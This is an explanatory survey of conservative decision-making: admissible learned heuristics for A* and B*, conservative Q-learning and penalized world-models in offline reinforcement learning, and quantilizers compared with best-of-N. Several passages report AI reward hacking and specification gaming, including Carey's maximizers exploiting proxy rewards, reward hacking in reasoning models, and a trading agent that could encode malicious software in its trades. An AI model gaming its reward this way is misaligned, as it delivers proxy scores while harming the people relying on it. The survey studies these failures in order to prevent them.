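On the corners, the new loss matched the full table's average value with less than a twentieth of the memory. Futuhi and Sturtevant call the result fully admissible, but the overestimation rate they report amounts to about 26 of the 88 million entries. These are real overestimates, because each entry covers some 490 billion positions of the whole cube, and the table's value is the exact cost of solving at least one of them.

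The learned heuristics reduced the number of nodes but made the search slower. *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Cost-Bounded DFS* (2025), by the same researchers, reports results on 50 scrambled cubes solved with memory-saving relatives of A*. The search with the learned corner heuristic generated about 13 million nodes per cube, compared with 29 million for a grouped table of the same size. It took 5.1 seconds with two graphics processors, while a parallel search with the table took 2.7 seconds on ordinary processors, because looking up a number is much quicker than running a network. On the 4 × 4 sliding-tile puzzle, a different learned heuristic cut the number of nodes from 30 million to 1.4 million, but the search took almost ten times as long.

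Sahay's method trains the network on its own estimates, so it doesn't need a table of correct answers. The target for each position is the cost of one move plus the estimate for the best next position, minus a margin of 0.1, and it can't fall below the value given by a known admissible heuristic. The training loss weights squared overestimates 100 times as heavily as squared underestimates. Finally, Sahay runs the network on 10,000 scrambled positions, finds the largest overestimate and subtracts it from every later prediction.

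A test on the 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle added these parts one at a time. The cautious targets alone left 8.2% of positions overestimated. Adding the lopsided loss cut this to 2.0%, and adding the final subtraction cut it to zero. The average number of expansions rose from 16.4 to 17.3 and then 17.7. On the 2 × 2 cube, A* solved 58% of positions within the 1,000-node limit using the finished heuristic, compared with 2% using h = 0 and 74% using the ordinary network.

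### Why a clean test is weaker than a proof

In Sahay's sample of Lights Out positions, even the ordinary network made no overestimates. A check of all 512 positions then found that it overestimated 69 of them (13.48%). The cautious network also passed the full check, but few interesting problems are small enough to check exhaustively. A test on 10,000 random entries would find no errors 99.7% of the time in a network with the same error rate as Futuhi and Sturtevant's corner network.

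Sahay describes the final subtraction as conservative, but it is also too small because of how the method measures overestimates. Finding the shortest solution for a position takes a lot of computation, so the method compares each prediction with the number of random moves used to scramble the puzzle. Some of those moves cancel out, so the shortest solution can be shorter than the scramble. If ten random moves leave the cube only six moves from solved and the network predicts nine, the prediction is three moves too high, but the comparison records no overestimate. The 100% admissibility reported for the 2 × 2 cube rests on the same comparison, so it doesn't rule out overestimates there.

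Rare errors are nevertheless less dangerous in A* than in best-of-N, which tends to select answers that its evaluator overrates. The harmful errors in A* are nodes that the heuristic underrates. The search avoids these nodes, and they matter only if they lie on the optimal route. If the corner network's errors were spread evenly, a 12-move solution would contain one about 4 times in a million. But if they are concentrated in difficult positions, they could affect difficult problems much more often.

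When a complete table exists, a program can check every entry and store the exceptions separately, as one 2008 method does. This restores the guarantee, but only for problems where someone has already computed all the answers the network is learning.

Another way to guarantee admissibility is to build the heuristic so that no setting of the network can violate it. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) starts from several simplified versions of a planning problem, each with exact costs. Adding up their estimates could count the same action several times, so a network splits each action's cost among the versions. Its last layer forces the shares to add up to one, which keeps the sum from exceeding the true cost. The heuristic therefore stays admissible even if the network is badly trained, though its estimates will be weak. In tests, the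 best learned version solved 137 of 348 tasks in the time allowed, while a faster hand-designed way of splitting the costs solved 285.

Le and Ngo (2026), in *AAC*, apply the same principle to road maps. Their program stores exact distances from a set of landmarks to every junction. On a map of two-way roads, the triangle inequality ensures that the difference between two junctions' distances from a landmark never exceeds the distance between the junctions. Every choice of landmarks therefore gives an admissible heuristic, and training only decides which ones to keep in limited memory. The learned selection reduced expansions by 1.9% to 22.7% compared with choosing landmarks as far apart as possible, across 19 combinations of map and memory size. A simple greedy selection did at least as well as the learned one in 15 of them. The guarantee also requires the stored distances to be exact, so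 here too the safety of the learned part depends on an exact component.

### B* keeps both bounds

Hans Berliner's B* algorithm, published in 1979, gives each node an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on its value. It stops as soon as one option's pessimistic bound is at least as high as every other option's optimistic bound. If all the bounds are valid, no other option can be better, even though the chosen option's exact value may still be unknown.

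Until then, B* can either expand the option with the highest optimistic bound, to try to raise its pessimistic bound above its rivals' optimistic bounds, or expand the closest rival, to try to lower that rival's optimistic bound. After each expansion, B* passes the new bounds back up the tree, and each node takes the highest optimistic bound and the highest pessimistic bound among its successors.

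B* would handle the earlier choice between options A, B and C differently from a purely pessimistic search. A's value lies between 2 and 18, B's between 6 and 8, and C's between 5.5 and 6.5. The pessimistic search picks B immediately. B* investigates A first, because A might be worth 18. If the bounds on A narrow to 11 and 13, it stops and picks A. If they narrow to 2 and 4, it drops A and decides between B and C.

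This only works if the bounds are valid and looking further ahead narrows them. Maven, a Scrabble program that used B* for endgames, got some protection against invalid bounds by widening all the intervals slightly after reaching a decision and searching again. If time runs out before the options separate, a program has to choose using the bounds it has. If it picks the option with the highest pessimistic bound, the guarantee for pessimistic search applies.

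## Conservative Q-values in offline reinforcement learning

A* can use optimistic estimates because it works out the actual length of a route before anyone follows it. Offline reinforcement learning is for situations that don't allow such a check. A hospital may have years of records of treatments and outcomes, but it can't let a half-trained program experiment on patients to test its estimates. The program has to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from the records alone.

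### How a fixed dataset produces overrated actions

Many methods learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The records consist of single steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For each step, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

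The problem is that the maximum includes actions that nobody took in s′. Suppose the best recorded action is worth 5, and the network assigns 9 to an untried action that is really worth 2. With r = 0 and γ = 0.9, the target for the previous step is 8.1 when it should be 4.5. The step before that gets 7.29 instead of 4.05. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximization selects the error and later updates spread it. This is the optimizer's curse, except that each inflated maximum also becomes a training target for other estimates. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a vicious loop in which higher values for familiar actions also raise the network's estimates for similar unfamiliar ones, which raises the targets again.

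Since the dataset is fixed, the learner cannot test and correct its guess of 9. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* calls such mistakes extrapolation error and demonstrates them on the simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents learned from the same stream of experience, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from an expert, but the learner soon drifted to non-expert actions and its value estimates diverged.

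The overrated actions also tend to be extreme. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared recorded robot actions with the actions that an ordinary Q-function rated highest. The recorded actions averaged about 60–80% of the maximum size, while the top-rated actions almost always lay at the edge of the allowed range, outside the data.

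### Conservative Q-learning term by term

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training objective so that the network learns lower values for actions the data don't support. In a given state, let b(a) be action a's share of the recorded choices, and let μ(a) be a distribution over the actions whose values the method should push down. The network minimizes

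α × (average Q under μ − average Q under b) + ½ × average over the data of (Q − target)²

The squared term is the Bellman error, which measures how far Q is from its target. On its own, it gives ordinary Q-learning. The average under μ pushes down the values of actions that μ favours, while the average under b, because of its minus sign, pushes up the values of actions common in the data. The constant α sets the strength of both pushes.

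If the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each action, a little calculus gives the solution for one state. The part of the objective that involves Q(a) is

α(μ(a) − b(a))Q(a) + ½b(a)(Q(a) − target)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives α(μ(a) − b(a)) + b(a)(Q(a) − target) = 0, and therefore

Q(a) = target − α(μ(a)/b(a) − 1)

The fraction μ(a)/b(a) is a density ratio. An action that μ makes more likely than the data do loses value, and one that μ makes less likely gains. With α = 1 and two actions:

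| Action | b | μ | Density ratio | Change to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.89 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | −8 |

Averaged under the data, the two changes cancel out. Averaged under μ, the value falls by 7.11. (This fall is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions, multiplied by α.)

Unlike the width of a confidence interval, this penalty doesn't depend on how uncertain the estimate is. The rare action loses 8 whether the dataset contains ten trials of it or a hundred thousand, unless someone lowers α as the data grow. If an action never appears in the data, b is zero, so the squared term no longer involves it and its value in a table falls without limit. A neural network limits the fall because its values for similar actions move together, and Kumar and colleagues note that a program can also clamp the values to a fixed range.

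In practice, the method updates μ throughout training to give a high average Q while keeping the probabilities spread out. The average under μ then becomes log Σ exp Q(a), a smooth version of the maximum, so training pushes down most strongly on the action with the highest current Q-value. The method adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 covers a simpler version of the method, without the term that raises values on the data. With one state, this version's solution is Q = target − αμ/b, so the two actions in the table would lose 0.11 and 9. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every action's learned value in every recorded state is at or below its true value under the policy, if μ gives no probability to actions outside the data and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, which shrinks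 with the square root of the number of records.

Theorem 3.2 covers the full version, where μ is the policy being evaluated. If α is again large enough, the average of the learned values over that policy's actions is at or below the policy's true value in every recorded state. The theorem doesn't bound the value of any single action. The penalty is also zero where the policy copies the data, so it doesn't offset the sampling error there.

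Without sampling error, any positive α is enough for either theorem to hold. Both proofs assume that Q-values are stored in a table and, for simplicity, that every action has nonzero probability in the data, so they don't cover actions that never appear in it. Kumar and colleagues extend the second theorem to linear functions and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

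The practical algorithm keeps changing its policy while it learns the values. A third theorem shows that the average bound still holds if the policy changes slowly enough, so the algorithm uses a learning rate for the policy that is at most a third of the Q-function's. Another result guarantees that, with high probability, the final policy is worse than the one that produced the data by at most a small margin, which depends on sampling error.

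### Why a bound on the average is not enough for search

Suppose both actions in the table have a true value of 5 and their targets are exact. The full version scores the common action at 5.89 and the rare one at −3. The average score under μ is −2.11, which is below 5, as Theorem 3.2 guarantees. But a search that compares single nodes doesn't average under μ, so it picks the common action at 5.89 over a fallback known to be worth 5.5. With the simpler version, the common action scores 4.89 and the search picks the fallback.

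In the idealized case with a table and no sampling error, no action can be overrated by more than α. The method raises an action's value by at most α because a density ratio can't be negative, and Theorem 3.2 ensures that the value of the next state isn't too high on average. Subtracting α from every score would therefore restore a lower bound for each action. This wouldn't change the ranking of the learned scores, but it would make it safe to compare them with exactly known values.

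This limit no longer applies with a neural network, which can overrate one node and underrate many others while the average stays below the true value. A search for the highest score will tend to find the overrated node, and a test of the average can't detect the error.

### The results in 2020

Kumar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on D4RL, a set of simulated robot tasks where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. When the data came from a single policy, it did about as well as the best earlier methods. Its large gains came on data from a mixture of policies. On random and expert data for the hopping robot, it scored 110.5, while no competing method exceeded 11.1. In a medium-sized maze where a simulated ant had to reach a goal, it scored 61.2 on a dataset where every competitor scored 0. However, on one dataset for a robotic hand holding a pen, it reached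 at most 40.3, while copying the recorded actions scored 56.9.

They also compared the predicted value of each learned policy with the return it actually earned. The table shows the prediction minus the actual return, so a positive number means the prediction was too high.

| Hopper dataset | Full version | Simpler version | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
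| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

Taking the lowest prediction from an ensemble of 20 networks failed badly, even though it sounds pessimistic. Both versions of conservative Q-learning gave estimates below the actual return, and the full version's estimates were much closer to it. These figures are averages over states, so they support a bound on average value, which search can't rely on.

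### Penalties for unreliable world-models

Another family of methods first trains a model that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. It then trains the policy on experience simulated by the model. The policy can try actions that are not in the recorded data, but it can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

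penalized reward = r − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action. If u is never below the actual error and λ is large enough, the policy's return in the penalized model is at most its real return. Yu and colleagues call such a u an "admissible error estimator". The term has a different effect in A*, where an admissible heuristic never underestimates value, whereas overstating the model's error makes the value estimate pessimistic. The guarantee resembles the one for lower confidence bounds, in that the loss relative to any comparison policy is at most twice the total penalty along the comparison policy's path.

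The theory can require very large penalties. One of its bounds sets λ to γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 brings a penalty of 0.99, nearly as large as the largest reward for that step. The working version of MOPO uses a hand-tuned λ instead. Its u is the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues say this choice has no theoretical guarantee. The standard deviation also includes ordinary randomness in the environment, so the method is partly risk-averse as well as pessimistic.

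*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) classes a state-action pair as unknown if the model's accuracy there can't be guaranteed. A policy that reaches an unknown pair goes to an imaginary HALT state and receives a bad reward forever. In practice, the method uses four models and treats a pair as unknown when any two of them disagree by more than a threshold. MOPO's graded penalty would let a policy take one doubtful step to reach a large, well-understood reward, but MOReL's cut-off rules out that route if the models' disagreement about the step exceeds the threshold.

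In its original tests, MOPO used data of a simulated cheetah running to learn a new task, jumping. It earned 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode. The same approach without a penalty earned 2,971 and varied much more between runs, so much of the gain came from the world model, and the penalty made it larger and more reliable. In Kidambi and colleagues' tests of MOReL, the value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. Without the pessimism, performance on three of their four robots could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

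Neither method can make up for missing data. Kidambi and colleagues proved that if the best policy depends on actions outside the data, any offline algorithm will, in the worst case, fall short of that policy. MOReL's return on the hopping robot fell from 3,642 to 2,354 when the data came from a random policy instead of a partly trained one.

### Signs of too much pessimism

The one-state formula shows how conservative Q-learning can miss a good action that is rare in the data. If μ always picks the good action, that action's value falls by α(1/b − 1) and every other action's value rises by α, so the good action loses α/b relative to the others. This loss is 2α when the action makes up half the data and 10α when it makes up a tenth. If the action's real advantage is smaller than this loss, the method ranks it below the worse actions.

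In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed random and expert data for two simulated robots, keeping the total at a million samples. Conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. Having fewer expert samples should cause some decline, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of conservative Q-learning's penalty. Their remedy gives rare samples more weight and penalizes the policy's average value only after departure from the data exceeds a set amount.

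MOPO fails more clearly on a hopping-robot dataset that was half expert data. In Yu and colleagues' own results, it scored 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9 and the same model-based method without the penalty scored 56.0. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also says that MOPO often fails to recover expert-level performance when the dataset contains it. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that too much conservatism causes problems even with expert data, and builds a milder penalty into the update.

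*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservative Q-learning as highly sensitive to the setting for penalty strength. The paper proposes an alternative that uses rewards from several consecutive recorded steps before relying on an estimated value, and it reports good results across a wide range of settings. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the update by computing targets from actions with low uncertainty, so that large errors have fewer chances to enter and accumulate.

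### Offline reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) challenge pessimism most directly in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. They begin with a choice between two slot machines. The data show that one pays out half the time and include no trials of the other. A large enough uncertainty penalty makes an agent play the familiar machine forever, even if the other is much better. Their Bayesian agent, which maximizes average reward over many plausible models, tries the unfamiliar machine briefly and then settles on the better one, losing a little if the unfamiliar machine is worse. This strategy requires that the agent can play repeatedly and that mistakes do little harm, so it wouldn't suit a system that has to commit to one answer.

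For robot tasks, the NEUBAY method trains on imagined trajectories that often run for 64 to 512 steps. Long trajectories reduce overestimation because they rely less on the estimated value at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. NEUBAY still measures uncertainty, but uses it to decide when to cut a trajectory short instead of subtracting it from the reward.

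Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY. The table shows average scores, leaving out tasks where the method scored zero in the last two rows.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
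| Ant in a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt performance on average. The comparison is somewhat biased towards using no penalty, because the other settings were those that worked best without one. But the penalty greatly improved results on some tasks, raising the score on one hopping-robot dataset from 54.2 to 105.8.

Pessimistic methods still lead on average. In Ni and colleagues' comparison on the D4RL walking and running tasks, the conservative method VIPO scored highest, at 83.6, followed by NEUBAY (80.1), with MOPO (70.3) and conservative Q-learning (61.6) further behind. In the mazes, the best conservative model-based method scored 64.9 and NEUBAY 28.8. The quality and variety of the data partly explain this pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality ones with moderate variety, but on only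 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with a narrow range of behaviour. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, also says that pessimism is often necessary when the data cover only some of the possible actions.

Following common practice, Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real simulator, and they say the methods they compare against were tuned similarly. This gives the designer an exact check that a hospital wouldn't have. If a method works only with a carefully chosen penalty, its benchmark score may overstate how well it would do on real records.

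Conservative Q-learning remains in use despite its lower scores. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) uses it to train a program that retrieves documents for deciding whether to approve a medical treatment in advance. The fixed dataset covers only a small part of the possible situations, and the researchers couldn't let an untrained program gather more data.

Pessimism during offline training may also cause problems later, if the system keeps learning from new experience. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models offline at three levels of conservatism, then continued training them online against a learned reward model. The more conservative the offline training was, the more damage reward hacking did online. But with only three conditions, the results would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

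## Quantilizers limit how far choice departs from a trusted distribution

Conservative Q-learning lowers the scores of actions that are rare in the data, and the agent then picks the action with the highest score. A quantilizer leaves the scores unchanged and restricts the choice instead. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash, because its goal doesn't include avoiding one.

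### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer uses a learned evaluator, a reference distribution and a fraction q. The reference distribution gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps the top ones until their reference probabilities add up to q. If the last action's probability would push the total above q, the quantilizer counts only the part needed to reach q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it counted.

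Here is a 0.1-quantilizer choosing among four things a trader might do:

| Action | Reference probability | Estimated value | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the market | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Research a neglected company | 0.039 | 12 | 0.39 |
| Rebalance the portfolio | 0.16 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Buy an index fund | 0.80 | 5 | 0 |

A maximizer would corner the market every time, while the quantilizer would do so 1% of the time, ten times as often as human traders do. With q = 1 the quantilizer would imitate the traders, and as q shrinks towards zero it turns into a maximizer over the actions that traders sometimes take.

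### The bound on hidden cost

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the reference distribution and s(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer can at most divide a reference probability by q, so for every action

s(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the evaluator's score leaves out. It can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

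Σ s(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the reference distribution's. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

Suppose cornering the market has a hidden cost of 200 and the other actions have none. The average hidden cost is then 0.2 for the traders, 2 for the quantilizer and 200 for the maximizer. Subtracting these costs leaves an average true value of 5.8 for the traders, 9.1 for the quantilizer and −100 for the maximizer. If the hidden cost is 1,000 instead, the quantilizer's average falls to 1.1, while the traders' falls only to 5.0. The bound still holds, but imitating the traders would have been better.

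Let c(a) be the amount by which the evaluator overrates action a, and let k be the average of c(a) under the reference distribution. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least its expected estimated value minus k/q. This bound doesn't use confidence intervals, and it holds however many options there are and whichever of them the evaluator overrates, but it is useful only if k is low. It is a pessimistic estimate of the average over the quantilizer's random choices, so any single choice can still be terrible.

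### Why no other rule with this cap does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal in a particular sense. Write v(a) for the estimated value. Among all ways of choosing s, the q-quantilizer maximizes

Σ s(a)v(a), subject to Σ s(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a) for every cost function c ≥ 0

The condition must hold for every possible hidden cost, since nobody knows the real one. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does, it would break the condition for a cost that falls only on that action. So the condition amounts to capping the density ratio of every action at 1/q. To maximize estimated value under that cap, a rule gives the top action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which happens when it has covered the top fraction q of the reference distribution.

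The theorem counts against the popular alternative of rewarding a system for a weighted mix of high scores and resemblance to human behaviour. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a rule that picks a single action from a continuous range has no lower bound on its true value, because any single action has a reference probability of zero. The resemblance term makes the chosen action look ordinary, but that action could still carry all the hidden harm.

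A quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where overrated options collect, because the theorem assumes nothing about where the hidden harm is. If the designers know that the errors are concentrated at the top, they can do better by cutting it off. In the earlier pool, 1 candidate in 100 is worthless but outscores everything else, and the rest have normally distributed values and noise. A 0.1-quantilizer gets an average true value of 1.15 there. Dropping the top 1% and choosing from the next 9% raises this to 1.27. But in a pool without such worthless candidates, the same cut would throw away the best ones.

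### Best-of-N obeys the same kind of cap

Best-of-N also limits how far the choice can depart from the reference distribution, here the distribution of the model's own answers. It can return an answer only if it draws that answer at least once in N tries, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its reference probability. The corresponding factor for a quantilizer is 1/q.

The exact probability comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

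Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ

Since F − F⁻ is the reference probability of y, and F and F⁻ are both at most 1, this difference can't exceed N times that probability.

Best-of-N, however, spreads its choice differently from a quantilizer. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives the density ratio for an answer at quantile u of the scores as Nuᴺ⁻¹. With N = 10, the ratio is 10 at the very top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and zero below it, whereas best-of-10 takes only 65% of its answers from the top tenth. Both methods cap the ratio at 10, but the evaluator ranks best-of-10's answer above a random one about 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the quantilizer's.

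A system can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many answers and returning a random one from the top fraction q. Sriraman and Block (2026) derive the same rule in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They maximize the estimated reward minus a penalty on density ratios above a limit M, and prove that the solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the reference distribution. They call this rule a top-quantile selector.

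The advantage is that the number of samples no longer sets the cap. Let ε be the rate at which the evaluator misjudges which of two ordinary answers is better. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss from best-of-N has an error term that grows roughly as N × ε. For the top-quantile selector, the term is M × ε, plus 1/N for sampling error, so drawing more samples doesn't make the bound worse. In the pool with 1 worthless candidate in 100, best-of-N is almost certain to return a worthless one when N is large. The 0.1-quantilizer does so 10% of the time, however many answers it draws from.

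Someone still has to choose M, and a bad choice does the same damage as a bad N. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer in this pool would return only worthless candidates. Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and they expect it to remain the dominant method wherever extra samples don't have to be harmless. They measure loss by win rate, the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against a reference answer. Win rate counts a catastrophic answer the same as a slightly inferior one, so their bounds cover a milder problem than Taylor's bound does.

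### Which hidden errors the guarantee covers

Taylor's bound allows for hidden harms but not hidden benefits. Carey analysed the case where both are possible. He defines an action's true value as the explicit reward plus a hidden part, which is known only to average at least −k over the human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if their behaviour shows it.

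Each entry in the table is the true value that a strategy can guarantee on average, with k set to 0.1. The demonstrations have an average estimated value of 5, and the top tenth average 8. The best action has an estimated value of 10 but is extremely rare in the demonstrations.

| What the evaluator may have missed | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | 4.9 | 7 | None |
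| Losses up to 2, gains of any size | 4.9 | 6 | 8 |
| Losses up to 7, gains of any size | 4.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Losses and gains of any size | 4.9 | None | None |

The first row is Taylor's case, and quantilization has the best guarantee there, provided q is sensible. If the top hundredth averaged 9, for example, a 0.01-quantilizer could guarantee only 9 − 0.1/0.01 = −1.

Carey proved that when losses are limited but gains aren't, no strategy can guarantee more than the better of imitation and maximization. A maximizer loses at most the limit, and a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of demonstrated actions can lose just as much, because large hidden gains elsewhere in the demonstrations can balance a full loss on every action in that tenth. The quantilizer also starts from a lower estimated value than the maximizer.

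If hidden losses and hidden gains are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another action less often. A huge hidden loss on the first action and a matching gain on the second would cancel out for the demonstrators but leave the strategy with a net loss.

The bound weakens a lot if actions can be even slightly better than they look. If an action can be better than it looks by up to c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, that is a drop of 9, which takes the 7 in the first row down to −2. MIRI lists a related weakness, that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. People's actions may have large effects that nobody can see and that roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer could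 lose the helpful effects and keep the harmful ones.

So quantilization suits narrow tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and surprises are mostly bad, such as running a machine that already works well. An agent that makes open-ended decisions with far-reaching consequences is closer to the last row of the table.

A quantilizer's guarantee can rest on a limit on the number of errors instead of a limit on their average size. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. They prove that with as few as two such states, a reward-maximizing agent can end up returning forever to a state with the lowest true reward. Their quantilizing agent picks at random among the states with high observed reward. Suppose there are 10,000 states, at least 1,000 of them have a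 true reward of 0.9 or more (out of 1), and at most 10 show a false reward. Then at most 1% of the states with an observed reward of 0.9 or more show a false reward, so a random choice among them has an expected true reward of at least 0.89.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three games, each with an explicit reward that differed from the true score. He trained quantilizers by having a neural network imitate only the top fraction of human play, ranked by explicit reward. He compared them with a network that imitated all the human play and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the explicit reward.

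| Game | Human games | Explicit reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

The maximizers got high explicit rewards but low true scores in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in each task.

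The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 scored substantially higher than imitation, but those with a larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the theoretical guarantee applies, because the hidden part of its score can only be a loss.

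The theory assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, but these networks only approximated it from limited data. The top 1% of the human games is about 38 games in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Having so few games to learn from may explain some of the disappointing results, though it less readily explains those at larger values of q. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad reward, but they give only weak evidence that quantilizing improves on copying people, which is the comparison that matters to anyone who already has good demonstrations.

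### Many choices in a row

The cap applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at every step with q = 0.5, each action can become twice as likely as under the reference, and a sequence of 20 actions can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. A harmful sequence that people would produce one time in a billion could then occur one time in a thousand. Best-of-N sampling compounds in the same way, so choosing the best of 4 continuations at each of 20 steps can make a sequence up to about a trillion (4²⁰) times as likely.

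Quantilizing whole plans avoids this. The agent draws complete 20-step plans from the reference, ranks them and picks at random from the top half, so no plan becomes more than twice as likely as it is under the reference. To get the same cap by quantilizing each step separately, the agent would need a q of about 0.966, which means dropping only the worst 3.4% of options at each step.

This safety reduces performance. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, wants a high total, and draws on a reference distribution that picks them uniformly. If it 0.1-quantilizes each pick separately, both numbers are always above 0.9 and the total averages 1.9. Such pairs occur 1% of the time under the reference, so this makes them 100 times as likely. If the agent 0.1-quantilizes the pair as a whole, it chooses such pairs only 10% of the time and the total averages 1.70. Using q = 0.01 for the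 pair would raise the average slightly above 1.9, but the agent would have to search through about 100 complete pairs to find one good enough. For 20 steps at q = 0.5, matching the stepwise agent would take about a million complete plans, while the stepwise agent needs only a few candidates per step.

Stepwise quantilizing is less dangerous if the harm adds up over separate choices. Each choice then has at most 1/q times its usual expected harm, and so does the total. The million-fold figure matters when harm comes from a combination of choices. In Taylor's extreme example, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and later runs the file as software. Each trade is ordinary, but a particular sequence of a million trades could encode a malicious program, which a bound that treats the trades separately would miss.

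#### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy developed a version for an agent that moves through a finite set of states, where its actions affect which states it reaches later. Each state has a known reward and possibly an unknown penalty. The reference is a policy, and the only assumption about the penalties is that this policy's average penalty is at most some fixed amount. A quantilal policy maximizes

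average reward − η × the largest density ratio of any state

The density ratio of a state is the share of time the agent spends there, divided by the share the reference policy spends there, with later visits counting for less. The constant η sets how much penalty the designers fear. The second term is the worst case, in which all the penalty is in the state with the highest density ratio.

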